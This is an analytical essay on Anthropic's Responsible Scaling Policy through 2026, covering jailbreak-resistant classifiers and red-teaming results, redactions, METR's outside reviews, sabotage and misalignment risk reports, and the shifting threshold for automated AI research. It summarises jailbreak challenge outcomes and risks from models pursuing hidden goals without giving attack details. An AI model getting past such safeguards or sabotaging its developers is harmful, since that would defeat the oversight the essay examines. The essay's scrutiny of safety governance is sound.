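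These are good arguments against requiring perfection, which few people would demand, but they do less to justify "significant obstacles" as the standard. The policy's red-teaming criterion is that realistic attackers be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that greatly helps them. A safeguard could be a significant obstacle and still fail that test. Anthropic deserves credit for setting out its interpretation, but it wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged its own compliance.

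In the report, Anthropic says it expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which could mean 36 to 73 days a year. If those days were spread evenly, an attacker who needed steady help would keep losing access, but if they were consecutive, they could cover a project lasting several weeks. Anthropic doesn't say how long it expects each period to last. It says it can often fix a vulnerability within one to ten days, but deeper flaws may take weeks or months.

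The figure is a forecast, not a limit. If jailbreaks were far more common, Anthropic says it would very likely notice and "consider costly remediations". The policy calls for Anthropic to specify beforehand what evidence would show that risk is within the accepted range. The public report lists things to watch, such as black markets for jailbreaks, but does not state how many jailbreaks would be unacceptable. It gives the Responsible Scaling Officer 30 days to investigate and correct a material change.

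### The evidence from red teaming

The main new defence is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor requests and answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic backs these up with slower monitoring systems, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets.

Anthropic ran a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Anthropic also cites an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues (2025), in which 405 invited testers spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's.

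This is good evidence that the method makes casual misuse much harder, but weaker evidence about the system protecting Opus 4. The production classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so it warned that they might be less robust. According to a footnote in the activation report, they also covered only biological weapons at first, which excluded the subject tested in the public challenge.

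To narrow the gap, Anthropic replayed known attacks against the new system, which blocked 98.3% of them. The earlier system, which had withstood the thousands of hours of testing, blocked 93.1%. This suggests that the new system handles known attacks at least as well, but the comparison cannot measure its resistance to new ones.

Anthropic's other argument was that people who get past the classifiers often get worse answers. It divided 24 novices into three groups of eight: one with only the internet, one with an unguarded model, and one with a guarded model and a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group's plans were no better than the internet group's, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better. With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic cautions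 against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade a model's answers as much.

The scores from the public challenge support the same conclusion, but less strongly than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic describes the unguarded model's scores as "consistently much higher" than the jailbreakers', but the jailbreakers scored higher on one of the eight questions. As Anthropic notes, they also moved on as soon as they had passed a question, so their scores understate what they could have extracted.

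Anthropic had also tested how well it could repair the classifiers. After it retrained them on variations of earlier attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the share of harmless material they blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions.

### What the public report leaves out

Anthropic redacted parts of the Safeguards Report to protect commercial secrets and security, and because some analyses were unfinished. An appendix shows where the redactions affect the argument. It contains no public evidence for two of the seven criteria in the ASL-3 deployment standard. Details of the threat models are "internal only", and Anthropic withholds its documentation on partners' platforms "for confidentiality reasons", though the activation report has a short list of measures for those platforms.

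The missing threat models matter more because Anthropic's reading of the standard depends on having identified the most likely routes to a weapon, and outsiders cannot check whether it did. Anthropic admits that protection is weaker against attackers who need only a little help or who take a different route. It thinks these threats are less likely but says it is uncertain. Only a trusted outside reviewer could safely test this part of the case.

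The public evidence on security is thinner. In the activation report, Anthropic describes more than 100 new controls, including requiring a second person to approve access to model weights and "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Security-related staff made up 5.2% of employees, near the bottom of the 5–10% range the policy anticipated. Planned improvements included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses", so some controls evidently had gaps at launch. Outside auditors had examined the initial design, but the report includes none of their findings.

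### The policy edits before launch

Anthropic had changed its Responsible Scaling Policy twice in the two months before the release. In 2023 it had promised to define the evaluations for each safety level before training models at the level below. It dropped that promise in version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, so the commitment would add "unnecessary complexity". It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its update page, Anthropic mentions the new promise but not that it dropped the old one.

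On launch day, Lovely reported that Anthropic had released a model it was treating as ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that changes go through a set process involving the Board and the Trust. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team, writing in a personal capacity, called a similar claim false. He wrote that the policy named CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 for both.

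Hubinger was right about the thresholds. But Lovely pointed out, after Anthropic contacted him, that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations". The new policy had no equivalent. This matters because Anthropic used the creative biology test in its case against ASL-4 without knowing what score should cause alarm, which is the kind of question the original promise was meant to settle before training.

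One reader of Lovely's article asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its word, given that it had not determined that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic had not broken the policy in force, because it had withdrawn the promise in March. The remaining complaint is that it did so shortly before the promise would have applied.

The other edit took effect on 14 May, eight days before launch. Version 2.1 had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. In version 2.2, Anthropic also excluded any insider who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or who can request temporary access. The changelog gives separate reasons for the two thresholds that require ASL-3 security:

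- **CBRN-3:** The danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft. The few employees able to steal the weights do not change the risk much.
- **AI R&D-4:** Internal sabotage, the main danger at this threshold, generally does not depend on theft.

Anthropic called the revision minor, but Lovely thought it a more significant retreat than the one he had first reported. The size of the change depends on how many employees can request access, and Anthropic did not publish that number or define the systems concerned. The CBRN-3 argument also weakens as the classifiers improve, because theft becomes more attractive when jailbreaks are hard to find. A thief who released the weights could give many people an unguarded model at once. Anthropic considers this scenario in the Safeguards Report and judges it unlikely.

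ASL-3 security became mandatory when Anthropic found that it could not rule out CBRN-3, but Anthropic did not publish the date of that finding. If the finding came before 14 May, the broader insider standard applied, unless Anthropic used interim measures that gave the same assurance. No public evidence shows that Anthropic breached its security requirements, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

Lovely still credited Anthropic with adopting substantial safeguards when it wasn't sure it needed them. A commenter on his article praised the system card and considered other companies far worse because they neither admitted the risks nor took reasonable measures against them.

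## Risk Reports, redactions and outside review in 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic ruled out the AI R&D-4 threshold for Claude Opus 4 by comparing a test score with a cutoff it had set in advance. By February 2026 it could no longer settle the question that way. Anthropic wrote on its update page that ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

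The AI research tests no longer distinguished between models. A critic quoted by the LessWrong user wunan noted that all of those in the Claude Opus 4.5 card were close to saturation. The card also reported a survey in which heavy users estimated their own productivity gain at a median of 2× and a mean above 3×. The critic thought these figures were probably inflated, but objected that the card contained "very little evidence" against an imminent, dramatic acceleration of AI research. Another contributor cited a study in which people overestimated how much AI sped up their work. If staff overestimate their gains, the model is less dangerous than the survey suggests, but the survey is also poor evidence for any conclusion.

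Anthropic again concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, and again warned that the judgment was subjective. It therefore added a second document, called a sabotage risk report. The 2025 policy required a written case of this kind for any model past AI R&D-4, identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write one for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, even if the new model had not crossed the threshold. This was a precaution, like the early move to ASL-3.

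In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also received the unredacted Opus 4.6 report, and reviewed both the February version and a revision that Anthropic sent in March (METR, 2026).

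### The February 2026 rewrite

Two weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change.

One reason was competition. The old policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". The other reason was that Anthropic could not specify years ahead which tests would show that a model was dangerous or which safeguards would then be enough. It had found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid".

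Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for each threshold that catastrophic harm is unlikely, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard on its own. The thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research, and no longer include nuclear and radiological weapons. The policy now uses "ASL" only as a name for safeguards already in place. Anthropic still plans to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that can help with known chemical or biological weapons.

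The argument about competition is reasonable, but in adopting it Anthropic gave up the central promise of its earlier policy. Some conditional promises remain. If Anthropic has a model past the automated research threshold, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety argument. If all the competitors at that level have strong protections, Anthropic will match those protections, delaying development if necessary. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether either condition held, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information too.

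Anthropic also acknowledged a drawback of relying on arguments, which is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. Until that happens, readers depend on what Anthropic publishes.

### What a Risk Report contains

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed Anthropic models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. Including these internal models partly closes the 2025 policy's gap on unreleased models.

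Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, requires each Risk Report to describe the threats considered, the evidence about each model and the safeguards in use. For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after those safeguards and discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold. It must also explain why the benefits justify the overall risk, and report noteworthy departures from the practices it described last time.

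Between reports, Anthropic must provide a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has publicly analysed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. The Board and the Trust must approve a report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

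In its first review of a Risk Report, in May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

### Redactions and compulsory review

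Anthropic may redact a public report for legal, intellectual property, public safety, privacy or other reasons. Since version 3.4, it must disclose that each redaction exists and aim to give a brief reason, which will often be "very high-level". This is still an improvement on the 2025 Safeguards Report, which gave a blanket explanation.

An outside review is compulsory only when both of these conditions hold:

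- **The report covers a "highly capable" model.** Anthropic has to conclude that the model crosses the automated research threshold.
- **The report is "significantly redacted".** The redactions must omit information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the Board or the Trust can each make this finding.

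The second definition is a good one because it depends on whether a reader can check the conclusion. However, it covers only what Anthropic removes from a report, not evidence that Anthropic never included. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in the February report. Yet that report relied substantially on non-public test suites, internal monitoring and the staff survey, which it only summarised. On a literal reading, a report like that might not count as "significantly redacted" even if readers could not check its conclusion.

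The terms of a compulsory review are strong. Reviewers need relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic and reasons to be candid. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, including whether any redaction bears on their disagreements with Anthropic. Apart from confidential information, they may publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic divide a report among several reviewers, so no single reviewer has to see the whole case.

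Version 3.2, from April, gave the Trust the power to request a review even when neither condition holds. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewers and receive regular briefings. This is the best safeguard against Anthropic misjudging its own thresholds, although a review the Trust requests may be private. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz questioned how independent the Trust could be. After reading Anthropic's stock market prospectus, he concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

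Staff are another check, since they can object if the public version hides too much. Before version 3.4, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted report. Version 3.4 narrowed this check by guaranteeing that report to at least 200 employees and giving the others a minimally redacted copy.

### The moving AI research threshold

Anthropic has changed the definition of this threshold repeatedly:

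| Version | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | AI R&D-4: doing the whole job of a junior, remote-only researcher. AI R&D-5: dramatically faster AI progress |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same idea, clarified to mean doubling progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects doubled progress, plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to accelerate further |

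Doubling progress is much harder than doubling productivity. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency must grow 27-fold, which normally takes three years.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in its Anthropic assessment, estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling overall progress would take roughly four to nine times as much effective labour from researchers at first, and perhaps ten times once they had used up the easier discoveries. She assumed that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, which means labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up in algorithms.

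By the same arithmetic, the 2× median in the Opus 4.5 survey would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. Even at face value, that median was far from the later threshold. It does not show whether the model could replace a junior researcher, which was the older question.

Version 3.4 also settled a disputed case. The threshold is not met if AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them, but the overall rate stays constant or slows because other sources of progress are weakening. Anthropic says it wants to capture the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admits that this has been hard to define. The change is defensible given that aim, but it means AI could be doing a large share of the work before the threshold is met.

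### The August Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering models as of 15 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument about misalignment as numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Readers can therefore see the steps the conclusion depends on, which was difficult in the 2025 system cards.

The report also corrected the previous one. According to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The gap lasted eleven months, and Anthropic revised its February assessment for the worse. In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on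 the personal blog ai.rud.is. The correction is a good argument for periodic reports, since outsiders could not have discovered the gap. It also shows that Anthropic's description of its own safeguards can be wrong for months.

Anthropic told the public that its leading indicators suggested an acceleration in AI research of "less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

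The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading. Readers could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.3, which mattered because the threshold was 2. No available measurement was precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

The case also shows how the burden of proof has moved. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to rule a threshold out, but under version 3.4 the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. The two policies' definitions differ too much for a direct comparison, but under the 2025 policy it would have been hard for Anthropic to rule out a threshold while admitting that crossing it was plausible.

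### METR's reviews

METR examined the August report in two stages. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called a relatively lightweight review, based only on the internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

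The work on AI research was much deeper. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to late October, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration.

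The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. The public data are therefore consistent with crossing the threshold but do not establish that it was crossed.

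METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, which included forecasts for future models.

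Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, especially if faster progress elsewhere is itself a danger. But the redactions also protect the company commercially, and outsiders cannot tell which ones serve which purpose. A full release would not have settled everything either, since METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for granting the access and accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all. He also wanted Congress to see the full version and endorsed a proposal to subpoena the company.

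In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR considered it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then, and that the public report had understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. Cotra, relying on the public assessment of the position in October, thought it had.

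### The 10 November filing

Anthropic announced its determination in its prospectus for investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November, it added that such late recognition had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and the overall pace of its work, not on observations of its current models.

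The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected pace. Acting on a forecast is also sensible, since benchmark results show a faster pace only after the research has happened, but a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the newest entry was still the August report.

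METR's work was not the compulsory review, because Anthropic had not concluded in August that any model crossed the threshold, so the first condition was not met. The terms also differed, most clearly in October, when Anthropic had a veto. METR still did much of what a compulsory review is meant to do, and by comparing the public and private reports it uncovered the misleading statement about acceleration.

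It is unclear whether the November determination makes the next review mandatory. The policy requires one when a report covers a highly capable model, but Anthropic based its determination on models it had not yet built. On a narrow reading, the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, could discuss a threshold that Anthropic says it has met, yet not cover any model that triggers a review. Anthropic could resolve this by committing to the review anyway, and the Trust could request one.

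Meeting the threshold calls for measures such as ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development and systematic tests of models' behaviour, but does not by itself require a pause. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The delay is to last six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), and Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The pause applies to general release, while the automated research threshold concerns work inside the company.
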